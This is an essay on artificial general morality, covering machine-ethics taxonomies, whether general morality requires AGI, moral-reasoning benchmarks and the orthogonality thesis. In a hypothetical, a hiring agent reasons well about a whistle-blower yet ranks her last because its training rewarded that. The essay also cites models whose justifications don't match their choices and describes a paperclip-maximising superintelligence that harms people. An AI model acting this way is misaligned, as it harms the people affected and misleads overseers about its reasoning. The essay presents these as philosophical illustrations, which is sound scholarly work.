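# Artificial General Morality and Its Relation to Artificial General Intelligence

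## What the phrase means and the ideas behind it

Artificial general morality is the idea of a machine that can judge what is right, and act on that judgement, in almost any situation, including ones its designers never foresaw. The phrase copies "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means machine intelligence that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, although researchers dispute the exact definition. "Artificial general morality" has no settled definition, and searches for the exact phrase turn up no work that uses it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build moral machines, mentions "artificial morality" and "computational ethics" as alternative names for the field. Among the closest expressions, though a looser one, is "Good AGI", which Sparks uses in *Machines and Moral Judgment* for a machine that is both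 generally intelligent and good, and which would have to make its own moral judgements.

The phrase can still have a fairly exact meaning. Philosophers and computer scientists have been classifying moral machines for about twenty years, and one of their classifications includes a general moral machine.

### Machines as moral agents

Machine ethics studies whether machines can have moral capacities and how people might build them in. It treats the machine itself as making moral judgments, whereas most of the ethics of AI concerns what people do with machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, trace the name to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. A symposium followed in 2005 and an edited volume in 2011.

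Philosophers and engineers both work in this field, and they don't always understand each other. Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, describes a philosophical branch, concerned with what computer systems ought to do and which ones people ought to build, and an engineering branch, concerned with what kind of morality people can actually implement. The two groups can use the same word differently. For example, philosophers in the tradition of Kant call a being autonomous if it gives itself the moral law, while engineers call a system autonomous if it does its task without supervision. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

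The field's central notion is the artificial moral agent, a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without real-time human input. Such a machine is autonomous in the engineering sense. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, require it to take in information from its surroundings, make ethical judgements on its own, and be able to act on them in complex and novel situations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that its reasoning must go beyond safety and security, so a kettle with a circuit breaker doesn't qualify, even though the breaker prevents fires.

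The standard classification of machines as ethical agents comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose paper *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) distinguishes four kinds. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences. Moor's example, which Wendell Wallach retells in a talk for the Carnegie Council, is the robot jockey in camel racing. Replacing human riders with robots affected the riders' livelihood and safety, though the robots make no moral decisions. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers made it so, without any representation of ethics inside it. For example, a cash machine pays out the right sum, as an honest teller would, but nothing in its program represents honesty.

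An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and acts on them. Moor compared it to a chess program, which calculates a good move from a representation of the board and the legal moves; an explicit ethical agent does something similar with a morally significant situation. Formosa and Ryan give the deliberately crude example of a self-driving car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because it is programmed to maximise total happiness. They don't recommend this design, but say that its program contains an ethical judgement as well as a safety feature, and that engineers could probably build a simple version already. The highest category in Moor's scheme is the full ethical agent, an explicit ethical agent that also has consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something) and free will.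 Ordinary adult humans are the only example so far.

*Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes Moor's scheme as almost canonical, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses how useful it is to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that Moor never defines a moral agent, which leaves it unclear whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Beavers finds the whole scheme anthropocentric. *Three Risks* reports his alternative, in which a moral agent is anything that does the right thing, "however determined", and responsible moral agents form a separate class.

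That would make moral agency much easier for machines to attain, but it seems too easy a standard for general morality. If a machine has done the right thing in every case so far and nobody knows why, there is little reason to expect it to do the right thing in a new type of case. Moor requires an explicit agent to act on moral considerations, which gives at least some reason to think its good conduct might extend to new cases.

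In their book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Colin Allen replaced the ladder with two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Ethical sensitivity is roughly how far a machine registers moral considerations and responds to them. Misselhorn (2022) gives examples in *Artificial Moral Agents*. A hammer has neither autonomy nor ethical sensitivity. A child safety lock has no autonomy and a little ethical sensitivity, all of it put there by the designer. An autopilot has plenty of autonomy but hardly any ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a computer program for teaching medical ethics, is sensitive to ethical considerations but does almost nothing on its own. Wallach and Allen call it "operational morality" when the moral quality belongs wholly to the design, as with the lock, and "functional morality" when the machine itself can assess a moral challenge and respond to it.

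Misselhorn concludes that the scales of autonomy and ethical sensitivity are independent. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) instead finds a hint in Wallach and Allen that how ethically sensitive a system can be depends on how far it can act by itself. The autopilot and MedEthEx show that Misselhorn is right about simple machines. The dependence seems more plausible for a machine that is supposed to cope with anything, because a device that waits for instructions never has to work out for itself what an unfamiliar setting demands.

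Neither scale measures breadth, though. A program could be highly sensitive to the ethics of withholding a drug and still be unable to deal with a forged signature.

### Domain-specific and general-purpose agents

Formosa and Ryan number Moor's kinds of ethical agent from 1 to 4 and observe that those at Level 3, the explicit ethical agents, can differ enormously in scope. A domain-specific moral agent (Level 3a) handles moral problems in only one area. For example, a system that applies the laws of war cannot advise a family doctor about privacy. A general-purpose moral agent (Level 3b) can act autonomously "in almost any situation", including moral situations that are new to it and that nobody designed it for. They describe Level 3a as a rough moral equivalent of narrow AI, which is good at one thing such as playing Go, and Level 3b as a rough moral equivalent of AGI. Their account of Level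 3b is the closest the literature comes to a worked-out definition of artificial general morality.

The equivalence is only in scope. It does not imply that a machine needs AGI to reach Level 3b, or that a machine with AGI would also reach Level 3b, and people who like the analogy can disagree about both.

There is a continuum between 3a and 3b, as Formosa and Ryan stress, following the robot ethicist Peter Asaro. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (2023) makes much the same division by purpose (uni-purpose, multi-purpose, general-purpose), then drops the middle category because "multi-purpose" shades into "general-purpose" as agents get better at more tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a finer scale for AI agents in general, with five grades of generality that range from a single specialty, such as one game, to every cognitive task that humans perform.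 A moral version could start with a program that handles one type of decision, such as whether to repeat a reminder to take a pill. The next would handle medical ethics as a whole, and a better one medicine, policing and schools. "Almost any situation" probably corresponds to the fourth grade, mastery of most domains, rather than the fifth. If so, a single embarrassing failure doesn't prove that a machine lacks general morality, since humans also fail in some situations.

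A general-purpose agent is still not a full ethical agent. Formosa and Ryan call a fully general Level 3 agent the "functional equivalent" of Level 4, so the two might behave alike in every situation anyone could set up. But the Level 3b agent lacks consciousness, intentionality and free will. Whether this matters depends on the question. Level 3b covers the judgement and conduct needed to run a children's ward safely, but a machine may need to reach Level 4 to deserve blame or have rights.

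Floridi and Sanders, quoted by Tolmeijer and colleagues, distinguish moral accountability from moral responsibility. An agent is morally accountable for something if it is the source of it and the thing is open to moral assessment. It is morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. A Level 3b agent could then be accountable for a bad decision without being responsible for it. Formosa and Ryan discuss machine rights using the example of servitude. Many philosophers tie the right not to be a slave to consciousness, intentionality and free will. If these philosophers are correct, a Level 4 machine would have that right and a Level 3b machine would not. It might still be wrong to treat a humanoid Level 3b machine badly, because people could pick up the habit and treat one another worse.

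None of this is settled. Stenseke lists many writers who think that moral agency requires consciousness, and others who reject the requirement because an outside observer cannot easily establish whether anything is conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) treats breadth of competence as important in its own right. According to the paper, an AI that reliably grasps moral norms and acts from them "across an arbitrarily wide range of circumstances" would exercise a capacity that people ordinarily consider very important. The paper connects this capacity to the first of two "moral powers" that the political philosopher John Rawls ascribed to persons. So a Level 3b machine might have one part of what makes someone a person, even if it lacks the rest.

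Conversely, consciousness and free will don't obviously give an agent moral breadth, though Formosa and Ryan assume that any full ethical agent (Level 4) has the moral equivalent of general intelligence. The only full ethical agents we know of are humans, and someone who judges well at home may not know what to do in a courtroom or on a battlefield. It is safer to treat breadth and full agency as separate properties that go together to some degree in humans.

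### What "general" can mean

General moral ability can mean at least three things, and a machine could have one without the others.

The simplest sense of "general" is coverage of many domains, such as medicine, hiring, warfare, and friendship. MedEthEx is narrow in this sense. In principle, designers could achieve this coverage by brute effort, writing a separate rulebook for each domain and a switch to select among them.

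Such a machine might still fail in a situation that no rulebook anticipated. Coping with new situations is a different ability, and it can exist within a single domain. The crash-avoiding car will never meet the same arrangement of pedestrians twice, yet it has an answer each time. Only the details change, though, while what counts morally (the number of people in each lane) stays fixed. New situations are harder to handle when what counts morally has also changed. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that the generality of moral rules has several meanings, one of which is the ability to decide, for any possible input, whether an action conforms to a given set of rules. An agent that follows "do not harm others" in this general way never directly harms anyone. That is a lot to ask of a machine, but it presupposes that somebody has chosen the rules and defined "harm". Before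 a machine can follow this rule, it has to decide whether giving an unwelcome diagnosis or reporting a thief counts as harm.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies the moral abilities of language models, thinks capable machines cannot avoid novelty of this kind. Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that as agents work in more settings, the number of possible choice situations explodes, and no one can write a list of rules to cover them all, just as no one could for humans. Any instructions people write will be incomplete and will need interpreting. Machine learning researchers call a case "out of distribution" when it falls outside the range of a system's training examples, and Lazar expects agents to meet more of these cases as they become more general. If that is right, wide coverage tends to bring the problem of novelty with it, though the two are distinct.

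Covering many moral traditions is a separate matter, because a machine could handle every area of life and every surprise from the standpoint of a single culture or philosophical school. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities name moral pluralism as one of the main difficulties in judging the moral competence of language models, and say that it calls for a new standard for AI deployed worldwide. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* cites a similar argument about artificial moral agents: the norms that designers embed in them carry the assumptions of a particular culture, so a workable framework has to accommodate the values of different societies.

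"Accommodate" is vague. It might mean that the machine reasons within whichever tradition its user holds. The machine can then give a faithful Confucian or utilitarian answer, but it isn't clear that it has any morality of its own, or what it should do when two users from different traditions want incompatible things. Alternatively, the machine might look for answers that people from many traditions can accept. Lazar's research group takes roughly this approach when it tests language models. It checks whether an answer is reasonable, meaning that the answer falls within a socially acceptable range and rests on good reasoning, rather than whether it matches a list of objectively correct verdicts.

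Formosa and Ryan are not very worried about moral disagreement. They reply to critics that plausible ethical theories still agree on a great deal, such as that killing people for fun is wrong. They add that in warfare and medicine, where builders have come closest to making domain-specific moral agents, there is already broad consensus on the rules of war and the principles of bioethics. This reply works well for those two fields but less well for Level 3b, since a general-purpose agent has to operate in many areas where no profession has agreed on a code. Their definition of Level 3b includes breadth and novelty but does not mention moral traditions, so a machine could meet it and still seem parochial to much of the world.

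### Judging well and acting well

Moral competence can also mean two different things, and this ambiguity runs through the whole subject. Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and divides it into analytical and practical competence. Applied to morality, analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to act as those reasons require.

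Moral understanding and moral conduct can exist without each other. Plenty of people know what they ought to do and don't do it. Others reliably behave decently but are very bad at explaining their reasons, and in some situations stopping to reason at all is a mistake. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* describes an extreme case, a thought experiment about a machine that endlessly repeats a fixed list of intrinsically good actions. The machine would act faultlessly without understanding anything. It would also have no generality, because it never responds to a situation.

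Writers on "moral competence" don't always say whether they mean its practical or its analytical half. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which sounds practical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and produce fitting judgements, which is mostly analytical. The same paper describes a stronger sense that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current language models lack moral competence in this sense. Two people using different definitions could agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is morally competent.

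*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that morality is a cognitive task, so a competent AGI must by definition have at least the moral reasoning of an average human. If that is correct, such an AGI would have some analytical competence but might still lack practical competence, since a system can be able to work out the right answer without being disposed to act on it.

Haas and colleagues draw a similar but separate distinction between moral performance and moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains performance as the production of morally acceptable outputs, and competence as the underlying capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The worry is that a language model may be a facsimile, imitating the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. A facsimile can fail on both of Lazar's counts. Its fluent explanation may not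 reflect a grasp of the reasons, and its good behaviour may vanish when a question is reworded. For general morality this is the more serious defect, because an imitation is least likely to hold up in cases unlike any it imitates.

### A care robot changes jobs

Suppose a robot on a hospital ward brings an elderly man his evening tablets and he refuses them. The robot has to weigh his right to decide against his health. What it should do depends on details such as whether he understands what he is refusing, how much harm one missed dose would do, and whether he also refused yesterday.

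A domain-specific agent could do this well. It needs an explicit representation of a few considerations and a way to balance them, perhaps rules from medical ethics or a pattern learned from experienced nurses' decisions. It also needs to be able to tell a confused patient from a stubborn one. It will constantly meet new patients, and it may cope with them because they differ from earlier patients in ways its designers anticipated.

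Now the hospital moves the same system to its personnel office to screen job applicants. There it has to consider fairness between candidates, whether a requirement is relevant to the job, and how much an employer may properly know about a person's life, rather than patients refusing treatment. Some of what the robot learned on the ward is now dangerous. Most of its work there was paying close attention to people's health, but it would be wrong to mark down an applicant for a heart condition that has no bearing on the job.

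To work in hiring, a domain-specific agent needs its makers to supply the considerations that matter there, provide new examples, and remove or restrict its old habits. A general-purpose agent needs to recognize on its own that the setting has changed, and that the heart condition, which was a reason for extra care last week, is now mostly a private matter. To do that, it needs both moral knowledge and an understanding of what job interviews are for, what an employer can demand, and what a rejected applicant stands to lose.

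A nurse might write in her job application to a hospital that she wants to leave her clinic because it gives patients expired drugs, and ask the hospital not to tell her employer. An agent built for fair hiring isn't designed to consider the clinic's patients, because they aren't candidates. It might ignore her complaint, or it might count it as disloyalty and lower her score. The sensible precaution is to instruct the agent to stop and call a human whenever an application raises an issue it wasn't built to handle. But recognizing such an issue already takes a little sensitivity beyond its domain.

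A general-purpose agent needs to recognise that people unconnected with the vacancy may be in danger. It also has to give weight to the nurse's request, allow for the possibility that the story is false, and remember that investigating a clinic is not a screening program's role. It may well call a human too, but it would know what to tell that person and why it should perhaps withhold the nurse's name for now. It would still judge her application on its merits.

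Moral traditions can complicate even the original task. On a ward where families expect to decide for their ageing parents, a robot that consults only the patient favours one moral tradition over another, even if nobody intended it to. An agent could be expert in hospitals, offices and whistle-blowing and still miss this.

The agent might write a flawless analysis of the nurse's letter and still rank her last, because its training had rewarded it for preferring candidates who don't make trouble. It would have shown analytical competence in a case nobody foresaw but failed as a general-purpose moral agent, since Formosa and Ryan require an artificial moral agent to act on its judgement as well as make it.

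## The view that general morality requires general intelligence

A care robot on a hospital ward has to understand pills. If it moved to a personnel office, it could not treat applicants fairly until it understood what a job interview is for, and in a school it would have to understand children. This suggests that a machine could behave well almost anywhere only if it understood almost everything people do, and such a machine would presumably already be an AGI.

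In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. To act well reliably in some domain, an agent has to notice the facts that matter morally there.
2. Most of these are ordinary facts about the domain, such as what a missed tablet does to an old man's heart, or what an employer could do with a medical record.
3. So an agent that acts well in almost any domain has to be able to understand the ordinary facts of almost any domain.
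4. A machine that can do this has general intelligence.
5. So artificial general morality requires AGI.

Formosa and Ryan come close to this conclusion. They think a general-purpose moral agent seems to need common sense and an understanding of natural language, and they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that these may be "AI-complete", meaning that only a machine with human-level general intelligence could have them. A domain-specific agent can do without these abilities; a self-driving car, for example, can choose whom to endanger without understanding language. Formosa and Ryan also write that creating moral agents "seems to be a subset" of the problem of creating AGI.

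*A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents* (Boyles, 2018) calls artificial moral agents "part and parcel" of AGI. It argues that an AGI would have most or all human cognitive abilities, and that moral reasoning is a central one, so an AGI should be a moral agent too.

Boyles argues that anything with AGI would reason morally, whereas the numbered argument concludes that anything with general morality would have AGI. The two claims are easy to confuse, but someone could agree with Boyles and still think that a much simpler machine could be good in every situation. Sparks claims that a good AGI has to make its own moral judgements. That doesn't show that general morality requires general intelligence either, because it starts from a machine that already has general intelligence, though part of the reasoning behind it helps to support that conclusion.

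### Why moral knowledge is mostly ordinary knowledge

A grandmother who gives a baby honey, not knowing that it can cause botulism in infants, means well but does something dangerous. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) calls such errors "instrumental mistakes" because they come from a false or incomplete understanding of how the world works. The paper contrasts them with "mistakes of intention", which an agent can make even when it knows all the facts, and concludes that a machine needs an explicit moral component as well as better knowledge. This is compatible with premises 1 and 2, because knowledge can be necessary for acting well without being sufficient.

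Formosa and Ryan discuss an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield in which a guard robot tried to stop others from falling into a hole but could not save them all. Critics said that making the robot more capable would help, but making it more ethical would not. Formosa and Ryan agree that a more capable robot could save more of them, but even the most capable robot sometimes has to choose which of two people to save, and then it needs a moral judgement.

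A language model's moral reasoning can fail because it misses an ordinary fact, as an example from *MoReBench* (2025) shows. For this benchmark, 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. For half of the dilemmas, the researchers used another language model to check how many of the criteria each tested model's reasoning met. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on such a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. The reasoning of GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of OpenAI's GPT-5, included this point.

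Gemini could almost certainly have explained this if someone had asked, but it failed to bring the fact up at the right moment. This failure is a version of an old difficulty in AI called the frame problem. Boyles describes it as the problem of how a system with an internal model of the world can tell which parts of the model to update after something happens. *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) also calls it the relevance problem, and argues that it supports the view that no set of exceptionless principles fully captures morality. People master morality without such principles. If that is correct, designers can't write a rulebook that tells a machine what is relevant in every case. The machine has to see this for itself, and the ability to do so in any situation is a good part of what people mean by general intelligence.

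Moral psychology also supports this view. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) reports that human morality relies on a decentralised and diverse network, and that research has found no discrete moral faculty separate from general cognition. People use the same memory, imagination and understanding of others to decide whether to tell a friend the truth as they do to plan a holiday. So there may be no separate moral faculty that engineers could copy.

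This is true of humans, but machines needn't be built like them. Humans have no special faculty for chess either, and play it with general-purpose memory and planning. Yet programmers have built machines that can only play chess. Perhaps someone could isolate morality in the same way.

Sparks gives a reason to think that the method that worked for chess probably won't work for morality. In chess, assuming the player wants to win, a good move is one that makes winning more likely, so a programmer can replace the word "good" with something a computer can calculate. No similar replacement is available for a machine that operates in every domain. Any fixed goal can lead to disaster, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should learn what people prefer instead, but Sparks replies that people have collectively preferred terrible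 things, such as keeping others in subservient roles because of their race or sex. The machine therefore has to be able to determine whether satisfying a preference would be good. This doesn't prove that doing so requires general intelligence.

### Whether moral ability rises with general ability

If morality draws on general cognition, we might expect more capable language models to be better at it. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of models with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each chose whom a self-driving car should spare in thousands of unavoidable accidents, which varied nine factors such as age, species and the number of people. Takemoto measured how far each model's priorities were from those of people in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million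 decisions worldwide.

The distance D shrank as model size S grew, roughly as D ∝ S^−0.10. By this formula, making a model ten times as large cuts the distance by about 21 per cent, and making it about a thousand times as large cuts the distance in half. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to human priorities, and this reasoning helped small models most.

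However, a model can agree with the public without being morally competent. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, and a model that matched people's preferences perfectly on those might only have copied their prejudices.

*MoReBench* measured the quality of reasoning instead and found almost no link between it and general ability. Scores on its dilemmas had correlations between −0.245 and 0.216 with four well-known measures of ability, covering user preference, general knowledge and reasoning, mathematics and coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a family known for competition mathematics, met only 26.9 per cent of the criteria for logical moral reasoning, the lowest of fourteen models. In three of the five families compared by size, the smallest model did best, partly because small models write out more of their reasoning and so have more chances to meet a criterion. After a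 correction for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families, but the correlations with the other measures remained negligible.

These results count against the expectation that moral reasoning improves automatically as models get better at mathematics. They count much less against the dependence argument, which concerns what moral reasoning requires. Drivers need decent eyesight, but among people who have passed the eye test, sharper sight probably does little to predict who drives well. Similarly, all fourteen models already had very broad knowledge. A better test would include systems that lack it and check whether any of them can reason well about unfamiliar moral problems.

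### Objections to the premises

An obvious objection is that many good people know little. Someone who left school at twelve may be more honest and considerate than a professor, and few people think a person has to understand bond markets to be good.

Part of the reply is that "good" here means well-intentioned, while general morality also requires right judgement and conduct. The grandmother with the honey is a good person, but she would not be a safe guide to infant feeding. The person who left school at twelve also knows a great deal by the standards of machines, such as what embarrasses people, how a promise works and why a child has gone quiet. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* described this kind of background knowledge as notoriously hard to engineer, and said that the effects of this difficulty show in the dilemmas discussed in machine ethics.

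But the objection does weaken premise 4. Someone who can't perform surgery can still see that a drunk surgeon shouldn't operate. Morality requires very broad but often shallow understanding, while AGI also has to cover difficult tasks like proving theorems and designing bridges. A machine could be hopeless at both and still know how to treat people in almost any situation. So general morality seems to require a large part of general intelligence, mostly the everyday and social part, but not all of it. Formosa and Ryan's word "subset" fits this better than the claim that a moral machine must be an AGI.

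Formosa and Ryan relied on the idea that understanding language might require human-level intelligence. Language models now discuss moral dilemmas in fluent prose, but people still disagree about whether any of them is an AGI. If none of them is, then either understanding language doesn't require AGI, or these models write fluently without yet understanding language.

Shallow knowledge of a domain is sometimes not enough. Whether a prospectus misleads investors may depend on a point of accounting, and a sensible person would then ask an accountant. A machine could do the same, which suggests another objection. Perhaps it only needs to recognize the limits of its knowledge and stop or ask when it reaches them, which would take far less than understanding every domain.

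This is often excellent advice for engineers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when the caller may be having a heart attack. A human decides what to do, so Corti needs no moral judgement. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers each answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins. There, Susan and Michael Anderson, who helped to found machine ethics, also recommend keeping humans involved where people disagree about the ethics.

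It works less well as an account of general morality. Fabio Fossa, another contributor, points out that a machine that freezes whenever a moral question arises is no longer autonomous and loses much of its appeal. Stopping can also be wrong. When a car is about to crash, there is no time to consult anyone, and Formosa and Ryan observe that a merely safe robot might never push you into a river but won't pull you out of one either. As the nurse's job application showed, a machine needs some sensitivity beyond its domain just to recognise that it has reached a limit. An alarm that goes off at anything unfamiliar can't replace that sensitivity, because it will sound constantly in a busy hospital and stay silent when a familiar-looking form contains something terrible.

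It might also seem that a machine's morality only has to cover what the machine can do. Alejandro Rosas, who also wrote in *Responses to a Critique*, thinks that designers can build all the ethics a healthcare robot needs into rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". A patient's needs are just facts for the robot to detect, so it never has to reason from a moral principle. Rosas expects machines to need moral reasoning of their own when they can learn about any domain of facts and move around freely, because their knowledge will then include social facts and the harms that people can do to one another.

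This objection seems right about toasters, and it shows that nobody needs to wait for AGI before building decent care robots. But a machine's powers are harder to define than they look. A chatbot can only write, yet people write to it about their marriages, their medicines and their plans for revenge, so its narrow range of actions can affect an almost unlimited range of situations. Erica Neely, in the same collection, argues similarly that an AGI, because it functions broadly, will end up in all sorts of situations, some of them moral, and that it would be impractical for a human to step in every time. So if morality should match a machine's powers, a machine with general powers needs general morality. The objection explains only why most machines so far have needed neither general powers nor general morality.

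### From forecasts of AGI to forecasts of moral machines

Formosa and Ryan use the link with AGI to judge whether anyone will succeed in building moral agents. Many experts, though not all, think AGI is probable in the medium term. Expert opinion is provisional evidence, and building moral agents seems to be part of building AGI. Formosa and Ryan conclude that there are "similarly strong" grounds for thinking that moral agents, including general-purpose ones, are probable in the medium term.

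The direction of the link is crucial here. Let A stand for the arrival of AGI by some date and M for the arrival of a general-purpose moral agent by the same date. Then

P(M) = P(M | A) × P(A) + P(M | not A) × P(not A).

If general morality requires AGI, the last term is zero, and M can be at most as probable as A. Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of having general morality by then. The chance of a general-purpose moral agent by that date is then only 40 per cent. To get "similarly strong" grounds, Formosa and Ryan need P(M | A) to be close to 1. That amounts to Boyles's claim that AGI includes moral agency, which the dependence argument doesn't establish.

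P(M | A) could be much lower than 1 for several reasons. A forecaster who predicts AGI may mean a machine that can do paid work or make scientific discoveries, and a machine could do both without being any good at moral questions. Even if AGI includes moral reasoning, a moral agent also has to act on its conclusions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that some gave justifications typical of a high stage of moral development for choices typical of a low one. A machine like that could pass a cognitive test of moral reasoning and still behave badly. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, AGI could have this problem too.

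Developers might also decide not to build such an agent. In *Responses to a Critique*, lead author Adam Poulsen says machines should make moral decisions only within predetermined situations, which would rule out general-purpose agents however capable the technology became.

The estimate could also be too low. If general morality needs only the everyday part of general intelligence, then P(M | not A) is above zero and a general-purpose moral agent could arrive before AGI. The forecasts that Formosa and Ryan cite come from Bostrom's 2014 book, which predates today's language models, so anyone using the argument now should start from newer forecasts.

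Formosa and Ryan were answering critics who doubt that anyone can build moral machines at all, and they hardly need a forecast to do that. Their simpler reply is that people also struggle to write down how an expert plays Go, yet machines learned to play it. This comparison makes moral machines look possible but doesn't show how likely they are.

### Whether morality needs experience or feeling

Some people would say that no amount of intelligence makes a machine moral, because morality also needs experience. "Experience" has two meanings here, and one of them is practice. Stenseke quotes Aristotle's observation that the young can excel at geometry but don't seem to become practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular facts, which take time to become familiar with. Machines may be able to acquire practice from records of what people have done or from their own work, so the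 need for it doesn't rule out moral machines, but it is a good reason not to expect wisdom from a machine because it is brilliant at mathematics. Gemini's results on *MoReBench* are consistent with Aristotle's observation.

The other meaning is feeling, or consciousness generally, such as what it is like to be in pain or ashamed. A machine that has never felt anything may not grasp what is bad about suffering. This version of the objection relies on premise 1, since it amounts to saying that only a creature that feels can grasp certain morally relevant facts.

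The usual reply is that a machine could do without feelings if something else served their moral functions, such as drawing attention to someone in distress and prompting help. The Andersons go further. They think robots are better off without emotions, which often lead people to behave badly, so long as the robots can recognise the feelings of others and respond properly. Ben Byford compares the issue to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He thinks that if a machine's moral decisions are indistinguishable from a person's, it makes little practical difference whether anyone calls them truly moral.

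There is no human example of someone who learned to care for others only by observing them, because nobody has ever met a person with no feelings at all. A doctor who has never had a migraine may treat migraines well, but that doctor has had other headaches. Even someone born unable to feel pain knows fear and disappointment, and can draw on those feelings to understand pain in others. When Formosa and Ryan call a fully general Level 3 agent the functional equivalent of a full ethical agent, they define what such a machine would have to do, but this doesn't settle whether anyone can build one without consciousness.

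Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, discusses an argument that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. People are competent at judging who is a moral agent, yet they don't know for certain who is conscious, so they can't be basing their judgements on consciousness. One objection is that people do reasonably know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check, as when people could recognise gold long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. Gudmunsen answers by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. This deals with the first objection but seems to weaken the premise that people are competent judges, because they are much less practised at judging whether a chimpanzee or a robot is a moral agent. Gudmunsen still requires a moral agent to have intentional states, the ability to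 respond to moral reasons, and autonomy, which human-designed machines generally lack.

Others also set consciousness aside. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) summarises the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that a system can be a moral agent if it pursues goals, responds to reasons and makes decisions on ethical grounds, whether or not it has experiences. *Artificial Persons* holds that even an artificial person need not be conscious or sentient. *Meta-ethics and AI* holds that forming rules, checking them for consistency and extending them to new cases is genuine moral reasoning, with or without experience, but leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility requires something more.

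Some of this disagreement is about what "artificial moral agent" means. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some writers use the term for something with rights and responsibilities, while others use it in a weaker sense borrowed from software engineering. Artificial general morality requires a moral agent only in the weaker sense, so feeling matters to it only if there are situations that an unfeeling machine would get wrong. If there are many such situations, general morality requires something beyond AGI, and forecasts of AGI are even less useful for predicting when general morality will arrive.

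Such situations are most likely to arise in intimate care. Rosas doubts that a care robot could make a patient feel cared for, in the sense of love or friendship, without mimicking emotions and adjusting them to each situation. The Andersons think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. If the old man on the ward asks the robot whether it cares about him, it can't honestly give him what he wants. It may still be able to identify the right thing to do, which is perhaps to answer gently and call his daughter.

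## Whether general intelligence would bring morality with it

Formosa and Ryan's forecast of moral machines holds only if AGI would usually have general morality too. Many people expect this. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes an unspoken assumption that AI systems become safer and more moral as they become more intelligent. One might think that a machine better than humans at physics and law would also be better at ethics.

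The main reason for doubt is the orthogonality thesis. Most of the debate about it concerns superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans in practically every field. Some of the arguments work less well for an AGI that only matches humans.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. A brilliant agent could have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The stock example is a superintelligence that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and uses everything else, including people, as raw material.

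Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The everyday word often covers more. If intelligence included good sense about what to aim for, his orthogonality thesis would be false by definition. Bostrom also allows some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis resembles David Hume's view that a belief, even a belief about what is good, can't move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume were wrong. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

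### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up. He treats intelligence as efficiency, meaning the ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations, whatever goes on inside the agent.

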